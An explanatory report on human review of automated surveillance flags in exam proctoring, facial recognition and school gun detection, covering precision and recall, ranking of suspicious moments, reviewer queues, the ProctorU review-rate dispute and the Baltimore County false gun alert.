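# Human Review of Automated Surveillance Flags: Reviewer Queues, Precision and the EU Oversight Duty

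## Flags, reviewers and the measures of error

In many surveillance systems, software flags what looks suspicious in exam recordings, camera feeds or student messages, and a person confirms or dismisses each flag. Vendors, schools and police forces often describe this reviewer as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well the safeguard works depends on how often the software is right, what the reviewer can still change, and how well people judge the clips and images in front of them.

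Suppose a student takes a two-hour exam at home with a webcam running and nobody watching live. The software later flags three moments. At minute 14 the student's face left the picture, at minute 52 a second face appeared, and at minute 97 the student pressed a key combination that switches applications. Respondus, a company that sells webcam monitoring for exams, includes all three in the list of events it gives customers. The next day the instructor opens the session, finds red marks on a timeline and watches the clips. In the first, the student had bent down for a pen, and in the second, a flatmate was looking for a charger. The instructor cannot tell from the webcam picture whether the key combination was a slip of the hand or an attempt to look something up, but still has to decide whether to report the student.

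Each marked moment is a flag. The University of Missouri System's *Automated Proctoring Flags* describes flags only as pointers to moments where a student "may be exhibiting suspicious behavior". SmarterProctoring's *Understanding Automated Proctoring Annotations* warns instructors that a poster or a reflection in a pair of glasses can register as another face, and reading a question aloud as speech. A flag can also apply to a whole session or a person. Respondus gives each session a "Review Priority" of Low, Medium or High, and its competitor Proctorio ranks the students in a class from most to least suspicious.

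A reviewer is the person who looks at a flag and confirms or dismisses it. The review queue is the ordered list of flags waiting for a reviewer. An alert is a flag sent for immediate attention, while the event may still be going on. The student's flags were not alerts, because the exam was over, but the flag about two faces at minute 52 would have been an alert if a live proctor had received it.

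Most flags are based on a score, and the system raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. In face matching, for example, the software rates the similarity of two faces between 0 and 1. Some police systems disregard anything below 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In exam software, the instructor may see only a setting that works like a threshold. Respondus offers Strict, Standard and Relaxed settings. Strict adds a flag for a face that is partly out of the picture, so a student who sits the same way in two courses can be flagged in only one of them.

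Reviewers use flags because watching everything is slow. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) deals with Duolingo's English test, where proctors review recordings after the exam. The researchers say that searching long videos for moments when someone looks away is tedious, and that people also look away simply to think.

Exam proctoring is one of four main settings for automated flags. Cameras in schools and stations scan for weapons or particular behaviour. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that in one trial aimed at fare evasion, the software flagged children who were walking close behind their parents. Police cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people. Companies such as Gaggle scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence.

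### Counting right and wrong flags

Each case the system monitors has one of four outcomes, because the behaviour either occurred or did not, and the system either raised a flag or did not. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 exam sessions, 100 of which involve cheating.

| | Cheating | No cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Correct flag: 80 | False flag: 45 |
| No flag | Missed case: 20 | Correct silence: 855 |

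Four fractions come out of the table.

- The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the behaviour really occurs: 100/1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80/(80 + 45), or 64%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags: 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags: 45/(45 + 855), or 5%.

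A single "accuracy" figure does not show most of this. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels everything as spam would be 90% accurate but useless. Similarly, exam software that never flagged anyone would be right about 900 of the 1,000 sessions above. The ICO also notes the trade-off between precision and recall. A system tuned to catch more of the real cases will usually flag more innocent ones too.

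Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, because both count false flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people scanned, often a huge group, who are wrongly flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it describes what a reviewer sees in the queue. POST reports that live facial recognition run by London's Metropolitan Police raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, giving a precision of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 0.0003%. The British Transport Police ran a trial at London railway stations from February to July 2026. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The false positive rate was about 0.0002%, if anything lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but precision was zero. One alert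 is far too few to judge the software by, but it shows that a tiny false positive rate doesn't guarantee that the flags a reviewer sees are correct. Precision also depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past the cameras.

Recall is seldom known for systems in use, because nobody records the flags they fail to raise. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* has columns for true alerts, false alerts and faces seen, but none for wanted people who passed unnoticed. On 29 December 2025, the force's cameras in the city centre detected 34,400 faces and raised 11 alerts. Officers confirmed ten as true, and the register lists the other as true but unconfirmed. The precision looks excellent, but recall can't be calculated from the register. To measure it, testers must know beforehand who is on the watchlist and who is walking past. The Office of the Police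 Chief Scientific Adviser (2026) accordingly states the accuracy of such software as a "true positive identification rate", which is recall for people whose picture is on the list.

The base rate can be just as hard to estimate. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of surveys by Newton and Essex in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. Newton and Essex caution that students probably underreport cheating. Even if students answered honestly, the surveys would measure the share of students who have cheated at some point, not the share of exam sessions in which someone cheats.

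Precision also depends on what counts as correct. Respondus calls a flag a false positive if the software marks a student as missing while the face is plainly visible. By that standard, the flag for the dropped pen was correct because the face did leave the picture, but it was worthless as evidence of cheating. A vendor can therefore report high precision for detecting events even when most flags involve no wrongdoing, and precision for detecting wrongdoing is what matters to the student. The result also depends on whether flags or sessions are counted. If the student in the example did try to look something up, one flag in three was correct, but the software flagged one session and was right about it.

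Precision also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Gaggle reports in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that its staff check flagged content for false positives before a school hears of it, and puts the share they pass on at less than 3%. If those reviewers judge well, fewer than 3 in 100 of the software's flags deserved a school's attention. School officials receive only what Gaggle's staff pass on. Even so, officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of the more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts they received over ten months to be non-issues, Fortune (2025) reported. Over 200 of those false alarms came from homework. The two figures cannot be meaningfully multiplied, because they cover different schools and periods.

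### Where the reviewer stands

A reviewer can act before anything happens to the person flagged, while the response is under way, or afterwards. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a human a "gate" if the process needs their contribution before it can produce a decision, and a "switch" if they can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself.

Exam proctoring normally uses a gate. At Rosalyn, another proctoring company, the software sends events into a queue, the company's proctors discard the false flags, and an instructor or other designated reviewer makes the final decision on the rest. Doane University tells its students to expect a review of flagged behaviour within one or two days of submission. Even with that delay, the review is a gate if it comes before any report or penalty.

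Human review before action can keep a false flag from hurting anyone, but it cannot recover a missed case, which never enters the queue, or undo the recording. It also works only if someone reviews the flags. In *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work*, McFarland (2021), then chief executive of the proctoring company ProctorU, wrote that institutions were reviewing only 11% of the sessions it recorded for them. The reviewer can also be wrong. In live face matching, an officer compares the two faces and decides whether to approach the person, sometimes with very little time. The Metropolitan Police say that trained officers review every alert before any action, and that in one year more than three million faces produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. But a false alert can harm someone without leading to an arrest. City AM describes the case of Shaun Thompson, whom police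 stopped at London Bridge in 2024 after a false match and held for around 30 minutes.

Weapon detection leaves less time to wait, and the alert may go out while the reviewer is still checking it. In October 2025, a system called Omnilert mistook a bag of crisps in a student's hand for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the school system's timeline, which the Baltimore Banner published, the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to a school police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student.

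Formally this was a gate, since safety staff notify the police only after validating an alert. But the system also sent the alert to staff in the building "for awareness", and it reached the police through that copy. The reviewers judged the alert correctly within two minutes. A reviewer in this position can cut a response short, provided the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert and they act on it, but can't undo what people have already done.

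The remaining option is to check a sample of the system's outputs after they have taken effect. In *Statistical accuracy*, the ICO expects organisations that test a system this way to document the criteria, the sampling method and the sample size. This review does not help people who have already been reported or stopped. Baum and Laux describe the correction as aimed at the system's future behaviour, which someone alters by changing a setting or having the model retrained.

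Unlike the other arrangements, it lets reviewers find what the software missed, but only if the sample includes cases the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food-benefit payments, gives an idea of the size of the effect, though it does not concern surveillance and its reviewers correct individual cases. When the software caught only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their error target by reviewing flags alone, and 25 did when ordinary review of unflagged cases was added.

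### The question for the law

On Baum and Laux's account, a person who must approve every case, and does so without real judgement, is a component of the process and not its overseer. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) uses the label more loosely. Its example system, Proctify, watches a student's face during an exam and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour, and the paper describes the instructors who receive the alarm as "human oversight actors". Receiving alarms would not by itself make them overseers on Baum and Laux's account. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says bluntly that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

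The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties, including human oversight, apply to systems in categories it classes as high-risk. For the high-risk uses in Annex III, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies those duties from 2 December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the oversight article as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. Does a human reviewer at the end of the queue make such a system acceptable, in practice and under EU law?

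## How systems score and rank suspicious moments

A reviewer usually begins with the session the software ranks highest. To rank sessions, the software scores short pieces of each recording, merges neighbouring high scores into events, adds up the events into a total for each session, and sorts the sessions by total.

### From frames to a ranked list

One detector counts the faces in the picture, another estimates which way the eyes or head point, and others look for objects such as phones or measure sound and movement. Each scores a single frame or a short window, often 16 frames (about half a second of video).

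These scores fluctuate from one window to the next. Suppose a detector gives seven successive windows the scores 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The reviewer would get two flags with a gap between them. If the software first replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the dip in the middle rises to 0.7, and the five middle windows become one event. *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026) smooths scores in a similar way, applies a threshold, takes a majority vote within each stretch of frames and discards any stretch that is still very short, because a human action lasts longer than a fraction of a second. However, if the minimum length is too high, this step also discards brief actions such as a quick look at a phone.

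Merging can shorten the reviewer's list. In the video system that Piehl and Ye (2026) describe in *LATERN*, it cut the average number of flagged intervals per video from 14.92 to 2.53. The system then ranks the merged intervals by the sum of their window scores and keeps at most six. Because the scores are summed, a long, mildly odd stretch can outrank a short, blatant one. For example, twenty windows at 0.4 add up to 8, while five windows at 1.0 add up to only 5.

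Exam software has to rank whole sessions too. The US patent *Systems and methods for assessing data collected by automated proctoring* (2023) describes one way to do this and mentions Respondus Monitor as a product that could include it. The patent gives point values, but it does not prove that any product works this way. A face missing for 16 to 40 seconds scores 1 point, and for 41 to 60 seconds 1.5. A second face scores 1 point if it stays for less than 20 seconds and 2 if it stays longer. The face of a different person scores 1 point for 6 to 16 seconds. A session's total of up to 3.5 is Low, 4 to 6.5 is Medium, and 7 or more is High.

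The patent also suggests reducing the points for a missing face when students are allowed to use notes, since they will lean out of the picture to read them, but it doesn't specify by how much. The table below uses three invented sessions of a 40-minute exam and halves those points.

| Session | Events | Total, no notes allowed | Total, notes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Face missing four times, 30 seconds each | 4 | 2 |
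| B | Second face for 25 seconds; face missing once for 50 seconds | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| C | Second face for 10 seconds; different person for 10 seconds; face missing once for 30 seconds | 3 | 2.5 |

With no notes allowed, the sessions rank A, B, C, and only A is above Low. With notes allowed, they rank B, C, A. The recordings are the same in both columns, but an instructor with time for only one session would watch A in the first case and B in the second.

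The student from the earlier example would get a low score under this scheme. The dropped pen counts as a short absence with movement in the picture, which scores nothing, and the flatmate counts as a brief second face, which scores 1 point. The key combination adds nothing, because the patent mentions attempts to switch applications as something to flag but gives them no points in its example tables. The scheme then subtracts 1.5 points for a two-hour exam, because longer sessions contain more accidental events. The session would therefore rank at the bottom of the list, even though the key combination was the one event that might have been cheating.

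Some events override the total. If a face is missing for more than 60 seconds, the session is rated at least Medium, and if the software detects a face for less than half of the recording, the session is rated High. The second rule often has little to do with conduct. The patent uses the same risk level for likely cheating and for video too poor to analyse, so a student can reach the top of the list because of bad lighting. It also proposes lowering the total for people with dark skin, because face detection can fail in high-contrast video. The software would have to classify students by race to make this adjustment.

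An early tool from Duolingo, described in a 2024 gaze detection study by Shih and colleagues, relies on the proctor to group similar moments. A model predicts the direction of the test taker's gaze in each frame, and the tool plots each frame as a point, with similar gaze directions close together. A proctor who notices a suspicious glance can select the area around it on the plot, and the tool highlights every other moment on the timeline when the test taker looked the same way. The tool doesn't rank anything. It also doesn't identify what the test taker was looking at, so ten looks at a wall clock would form the same kind of cluster as ten looks at hidden notes.

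The researchers proposed, but had not yet run, a comparison of three arrangements: proctors working without the plot, software that applies a threshold to the gaze directions, and proctors working with the plot. A group of proctors would judge every interval marked by any of the three and decide by majority vote. These votes would give precision directly but overstate recall, because the group would never see a glance that all three had missed. The researchers expected the software alone to do poorly, since it has no data on where the screen is in relation to the camera and the test taker. They also had 11 proctors try the tool on 300 test sessions and fill in a survey. The answers showed that the proctors liked the tool, but not whether they judged any better with it.

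### Named behaviours and unusual behaviour

The detectors in these examples are of two main kinds. Some look for named behaviours, such as a second face or a phone, and learn from examples of each. Others, known as anomaly detectors, learn what is normal and flag whatever departs from it. Many systems for crime footage fall between the two. They learn from videos that people have labelled as normal or as containing an anomaly, without marking where the anomaly occurs.

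Anomaly detectors are attractive because nobody has to list every way of cheating or every kind of crime beforehand. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) built a deliberately simple one. It turns each frame into a list of numbers and gives the frame a high score if those numbers are far from those of its five nearest neighbours in normal footage. The proctoring patent applies a similar idea to the time students spend on exam questions. If other students spent 35 seconds on a question, the system may flag a student who spent four minutes or only five seconds.

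A detector that learns from the rest of the class scores how unusual a behaviour is, whether or not exam rules prohibit it. If a student has a tic that jerks the head to the left every half-minute, the detector will give it a high score every time because hardly anyone else does this. The session total will grow with each repetition, even though no exam rule forbids the movement. If half the class copies answers from the same website, the detector learns to treat copying as normal.

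Careful design can help the student with the tic. The patent's method compares the angle of the student's face with its angle in the first minute, and gives no points as long as the student faces the screen for more than half of the time. Brief jerks would therefore add no points, but reading from notes taped next to the webcam wouldn't either. Switching to named behaviours doesn't solve the problem, because a detector for "looking away" will also flag the tic. The rules prohibit using outside help, and looking away is only a proxy for that.

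Rashidi makes the same point about surveillance cameras. In the datasets he used, the "anomalies" include a bicycle on a walkway and a person running. His main finding is that detectors do much worse when the camera changes. The usual measure in this field is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. On a scale of 0 to 100, random scoring gets 50 and a perfect ordering gets 100. Rashidi's detectors averaged 70.4 when the normal footage and the test footage came from the same dataset, but 49.9 when they came from different ones, because the detectors had learned what one place looks like.

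Even on familiar scenes, catching 90% of the anomalous frames produced about 26,400 false alarms an hour, in video with 36,000 frames an hour. Each false alarm is a single frame, so merging them would leave far fewer events, and better detectors exist. But if a threshold flags most of the normal footage, the reviewer still has almost as much to watch as before.

### Models that give reasons

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) uses movement to choose which frames to examine closely. A vision-language model writes a caption for each chosen frame, and a language model rates the caption from 0 to 1 for signs of violence, accidents or suspicious behaviour. *LATERN*, the system that merges intervals, also gives its model a short summary of what happened earlier in the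 video and writes one explanation for each merged event. Neither system needs further training on labelled anomalies. The table shows their frame-level AUC on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Piehl and Ye | Dawoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime (290 test videos, 13 types of anomaly) | 87.63 | 84.30 |
| XD-Violence (800 test videos, 6 types) | 90.14 | 91.91 |
| MSAD | not tested | 87.88 |
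| ShanghaiTech | not tested | 78.96 |

A written reason could help a reviewer, who can read "a man reaches over the counter" before opening the clip. People who compared explanations in the *LATERN* study preferred those for whole events 80.5% of the time. But when Piehl and Ye asked another language model to name the type of anomaly from the explanation's text alone, it was right 27.91% of the time. That is better than guessing among 13 types, but most of the explanations evidently didn't make clear what kind of incident the video showed.

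The reason a system gives for a flag may also have little to do with the score. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) ran a model called Holmes-VAU on a robbery video with two different prompts, one of which told it to ignore a person in the scene. The explanation changed, though it still mentioned that person, and the anomaly score hardly moved. One video can't show how often this happens. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev argue more broadly that such systems usually produce the description and the score in separate branches, so the description covers what is in the scene, not why the system flagged it. They name one system, VERA, as an exception.

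*MoG-VLM* also computes its score from the captions, so errors and omissions in the captions affect the score. *LATERN* counts certain keywords in its explanations as part of the score, but removing them lowered its AUC on UCF-Crime only from 87.63 to 87.36, while removing the model's yes-or-no verdict lowered it to 67.02. A reviewer therefore learns something about the clip from a convincing explanation, but not necessarily why the clip is in the queue.

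### Why a high AUC can hide a poor list

Far more than one in ten of a system's flags can be wrong even when its AUC is near 90. For example, a system might rank 1,000 frames, 10 of them anomalous, by putting 100 normal frames first, then the 10 anomalous ones, then the remaining 890 normal ones. Each anomalous frame outranks 890 of the 990 normal frames, so the AUC is 89.9. But a reviewer who looks at the top 100 finds no anomalies, and precision at 100, the share of correct flags among the 100 highest-ranked, is zero.

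Real results show a milder version of the same gap. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) tested four small open models on UCF-Crime. With yes-or-no questions and scores based on the probability of a "Yes", the models reached an average AUC of 85.32, but their average precision was only 39.88. Average precision is the average of the precision at successive points down the list, so it gives much more weight to the top. Size made little difference in one model family, where average precision was 41.91 with 2 billion parameters and 43.87 with 38 billion.

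Across all the answer formats in the study, a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of normal frames caught 16.46% of the anomalous ones. UCF-Crime has about 88,000 anomalous test frames and just over a million normal ones, so that threshold would produce roughly 14,500 correct flags and 10,200 false ones, a precision of about 59%. Precision would be lower in most real feeds, because almost 8% of the test frames are anomalous and most real feeds have a far smaller share.

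The gap is largest for rare events. For abuse, one of the 13 types, the AUC was 94.73 and the average precision 0.33. For shoplifting, the figures were 83.29 and 4.81. Part of the reason is that these events occupy few frames compared with the normal video. A shop's security staff face the same imbalance, so it does not justify relying on AUC.

Song and Lee also found that the form of a model's answer can make the ranking much worse. If a model gives one clip a 56% probability of being anomalous and another 94%, it answers "Yes" to both, and the reviewer can't tell which to open first. With yes-or-no answers, average AUC on UCF-Crime fell from 85.32 to 72.20. Asking for a rating instead gave limited help, because the models used only about 13 or 14 of the 91 possible ratings and many clips still tied.

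All of these figures count frames, but reviewers deal with events. On a dataset called NWPUC, Rashvand and colleagues tested three detectors with AUCs between 61.7 and 63.5. When they turned the scores into events, just under 10% of the detected events matched a real one, even though the two only had to share a fifth of the total time they covered. The same detectors did much better on ShanghaiTech, where the one with the highest AUC, 86.6, reached an event precision of about 65%. AUC is of some use, but a school or shop can't tell from it how many flags will be worth opening. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds that neither AUC nor average precision takes account of delay, which matters for alerts, and proposes a version of average precision that rewards early detection.

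The standard figure, frame-level AUC, also compares frames from all the test videos, so a system can do well by giving higher scores to some cameras than to others. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, took the scores of 16 detectors on UCF-Crime and compared frames only within the same video. AUCs of about 84 to 92 fell to between 68 and 80 for all but one detector, which still scored 86.79. The ranking of detectors also changed, and the half-point gaps that researchers often present as progress were too small to tell similar detectors apart.

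The same audit found that every detector's scores for normal footage differed systematically with the video's resolution or colour encoding. These differences largely cancel out in the overall AUC, so they aren't visible in the benchmark figure. In a control room that ranks clips from many cameras together, some cameras could keep appearing near the top because of how they record.

### Joining clips from different cameras

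The flags described so far each come from one recording, but some systems also follow a person from camera to camera, and these can produce a false account from genuine footage. *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* (Eurasia Review, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. At 8:14 a camera records someone entering the pharmacy, and at 8:20 another records a nurse crossing the lobby. No camera covers the corridor between the two places. If the software matches both clips to the same person, it draws a single route, and a security officer may conclude that the nurse has just left the pharmacy.

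The officer can't find the mistake by checking the two clips, because both are real. The software wrongly joined clips of two different people, and the officer has no footage of the six minutes in between. The opposite error is a broken track, where the software treats one person as two and splits a real intruder's route into pieces that look harmless. A stricter standard for joining clips tends to produce fewer false routes and more broken tracks.

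Errors also add up along a route. A route through six cameras needs five joins. If each join is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole route is correct only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In practice the errors probably aren't independent. For instance, a uniform that many people wear makes several joins harder at once.

A vendor can score well on two related tests without having shown that its software can follow anyone through a building. MOTChallenge, a well-known tracking benchmark, works within a single camera and gives a person a new identity after they leave the picture and come back, as Eurasia Review points out. The original scope of a US government evaluation of face recognition in video excluded tracking across successive cameras.

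The wording of a result can also claim more than the cameras recorded. "A nurse appears in the lobby" describes a clip, but "the nurse left the pharmacy" describes a journey that no camera recorded. An AI assistant that writes incident reports may turn the first into the second. That sentence can then end up in a shift report or a disciplinary file, and correcting the tracking display won't change it there. The article recommends that such systems show the last confirmed sighting, the next one and the gap between them, and that they allow a doubtful link to be left unresolved.

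## How flags pass through a reviewer queue

The customer usually decides where a flag goes first. Exam software can send it straight to the instructor, or to proctors at the vendor who pass on only what they confirm. Gun detection offers a similar choice. Omnilert, whose system raised the alert at Kenwood High School, says either its own monitoring centre or the customer's security centre can check a detection.

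### From flag to decision

Reviewers see very different material depending on the system. At ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, an employee judges a screenshot from the camera feed, according to the Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2025). Omnilert sends still images and a short video clip. Instructors who use the proctoring company Honorlock get a risk level and can click on a violation to jump to that moment, as Lamar University's *Reviewing Honorlock Exam Results Quickly* explains. *Review+*, from ProctorU's parent company Meazure Learning, lists more material: written notes, a video of the student, a screen recording and the chat logs. A screen recording could have shown what the student in the first example did after pressing the key combination, which the webcam picture could not show.

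The file covers little beyond the exam session. ProctorU's guide for instructors describes a timeline of a single appointment, showing the pre-exam checks, incidents and proctors' comments. An instructor has to learn from another source that a student has a tic or looks after a small child.

Reviewers often see somebody else's verdict too. Honorlock labels a violation "Confirmed" once a person has verified it, and Lamar advises its instructors to filter the list to show only verified violations and high-priority flags. Tufts' *For Instructors* is more sceptical of ProctorU's reports, telling instructors that most flagged actions are false positives and that they must check both the report and the video. At Tufts, a student who closes ProctorU before logging out of the course website gets a low-priority incident report.

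A reviewer can usually dismiss a flag, confirm it or pass it to someone else, though not every reviewer can do all three. Meazure Learning's *Online Proctoring* (2022) describes a process in which the proctor notes suspicious events and, during live exams, passes them to intervention specialists. A separate team writes an incident report for the client if it decides one is warranted. The proctor therefore needs another team's agreement to accuse a student, but can dismiss a flag without anyone checking the decision unless one of the company's quality audits covers the session.

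Review times range from seconds to days. Omnilert says its staff can verify a detection in as little as three seconds, and that the system can dispatch police, lock doors and sound alarms two seconds later. Meazure Learning allows 72 hours for reviewing an exam recording and says it completes 99% of reviews within 24 hours. A proctor has time to replay a clip and ask a colleague about it, while a person checking for guns relies mostly on a first impression.

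YouTestMe's exam platform keeps recordings for 30 days by default, according to its *Record & Review Process*. Honorlock's *The AI-Only Trap* cites survey respondents whose disciplinary cases took weeks to resolve, so a recording could be deleted before a student appeals unless someone saves it.

A reviewer's decision doesn't necessarily reach the software. Meazure Learning's overview of its process ends with the report to the client. If a reviewer dismisses a flag for a barking dog and nobody changes a setting or retrains the detector, the software will flag the same barking in the next exam.

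### Who does the reviewing

Four kinds of reviewer appear in these systems, and some flags pass through the hands of several.

| Reviewer | What they know | What they can decide | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The student, the exam and its rules | Whether to drop the flag, talk to the student or report the case | The school or university |
| Vendor's staff | Many similar clips and the customer's rules, but little about the student | Whether the customer hears about the flag | Their employer, which has a contract with the customer |
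| Control-room operator | A picture or short clip and the camera's location | Whether to cancel the alert or call for a response | The school district or security company |
| Officer in the street | A brief report, perhaps a picture, and whatever is visible on arrival | Whether to stop, search or release someone | The police force and the courts |

The teacher is the only one of the four who can easily ask for an explanation before deciding. Vendor staff see far more clips than any teacher, which should help them recognise harmless behaviour, but their employer sells the software whose flags they check.

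A vendor can place responsibility for a wrong accusation on its customer. Proctorio says its software doesn't determine whether exam integrity was breached and leaves every such decision to the institution. EFF, a digital rights group, calls this blame-shifting, because proctoring companies also advertise how well their tools detect cheating. Proctorio's description is accurate only if someone at the institution opens the flags before deciding, and a competitor reported in 2021 that most institutions didn't.

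### ProctorU and the unopened flags

On 24 May 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling services in which software recorded an exam, flagged suspicious moments and left the review to the school. ProctorU (2021) gave three reasons in its press release: schools did not review sessions consistently, the flags could implicate innocent students, and the review added to instructors' workload. The software might flag a student for rubbing their eyes or a dog barking in the background. Reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student.

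ProctorU has described its 11% review rate in different ways. McFarland applied it to all recorded sessions in Times Higher Education, while the press release refers to sessions that the software had tagged as suspicious. EFF quotes a third version, in which about 10% of faculty members review the video. If the software flagged a quarter of all sessions and instructors opened only flagged ones, 11% of recorded sessions would be 44% of flagged sessions. Higher Ed Dive also reported the figure as a share of flagged sessions, so that is probably what the company meant. The press release doesn't give the number of sessions or the period. ProctorU also had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, because it was about to sell human review to the same customers.

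ProctorU supported its figure by citing an audit at the University of Iowa, where it said faculty had reviewed just 14% of flagged sessions. Miller (2020) reported in a local newspaper article, *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, that the university's online education department had offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors, and 73% of the instructors declined. The 14% applied only to alerts in their courses. For the other 27% of instructors, the department reviewed more than 90% of alerts. If every course produced the same number of alerts, roughly 35% of all alerts were reviewed.

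The Iowa audit therefore supports ProctorU's complaint about instructors, but not its conclusion that the vendor had to take over. The university instead made review by its own department the default. This seems to have worked better because reviewing flags was part of the department staff's job, while instructors had to fit it in around their teaching.

ProctorU put its own staff first in the queue. Under its 2021 policy, Higher Ed Dive reported, a trained proctor and one other person had to verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report. The institution still decided whether a student was guilty. McFarland wrote that a proctor's involvement cut the number of incidents reaching faculty by 85%. He also wrote that instructors paid more attention to the remaining incidents and were more likely to decide correctly, but he gave no figures for either claim.

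Meazure Learning now sells three versions of this arrangement. In Record+, the student takes the exam without meeting a proctor, and a proctor reviews the recording afterwards. Review+ adds a live proctor who checks the student's identity and room at the start. In Live+, a proctor watches throughout and can step in, and company staff audit any incident before reporting it to the client. In all three, the instructor gets a short list of incidents that reviewers have already judged, and may never learn which ones they dismissed.

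Honorlock has a person check flags earlier, while the exam is still running. Its software alerts a live proctor, who looks at the situation and may enter the session. The company says this filters out false positives before they reach faculty and spares instructors hours of video. That may well be true, but a proctor who misjudges the situation interrupts an innocent student mid-exam, and the instructor can't restore the lost time or concentration by dismissing the flag later.

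Some critics object to the monitoring itself, regardless of who reviews the flags. Albert Cahn, who ran the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, welcomed ProctorU's decision but told Higher Ed Dive that he could not see how the company could defend remote proctoring at all, given the stress it causes students. A better review queue would not resolve that objection, because the camera is on for every student, flagged or not.

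### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Taki Allen, the 16-year-old whose bag of crisps set off the alert at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside the school with three friends on 20 October 2025 for a lift home after football practice. The table below reconstructs what happened to the alert, using the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the state inspector general's findings as reported by The Banner, and the four students' complaint, filed in November 2026, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

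| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software gives a 90% probability of a gun, and Omnilert's monitoring staff approve the image (complaint) |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out; 15 people receive it, five from the school system and ten from the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
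| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers (complaint) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The district's account begins with the alert and leaves out the review by the vendor, Omnilert. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified and forwarded it within seconds. So one human reviewer confirmed a false flag, and three others corrected it about two minutes later. Armed police still came, even though one of those three represented the police.

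The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. According to the inspector general, someone zooming in on a phone could miss the message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that the cancellation became apparent only after attempts to reach the safety staff and a conversation with police, who had by then cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer, however, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation. If the inspector general is right, the principal did not know about the cancellation and so could not have overridden it.

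Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, but by then the alert had also spread outside the system. The complaint alleges that the principal took a screenshot and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Canceling an alert doesn't change a screenshot of it. By the time the flag brought officers to the school, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's broader point that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

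The officers in the street were the last people who could have dismissed the flag. According to the complaint, they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. They ordered the four boys to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one officer thanked them for not running away, because that "would have been a real problem". The officers found no gun, so this final review reached the correct result, but only after the boys had been held at gunpoint and handcuffed.

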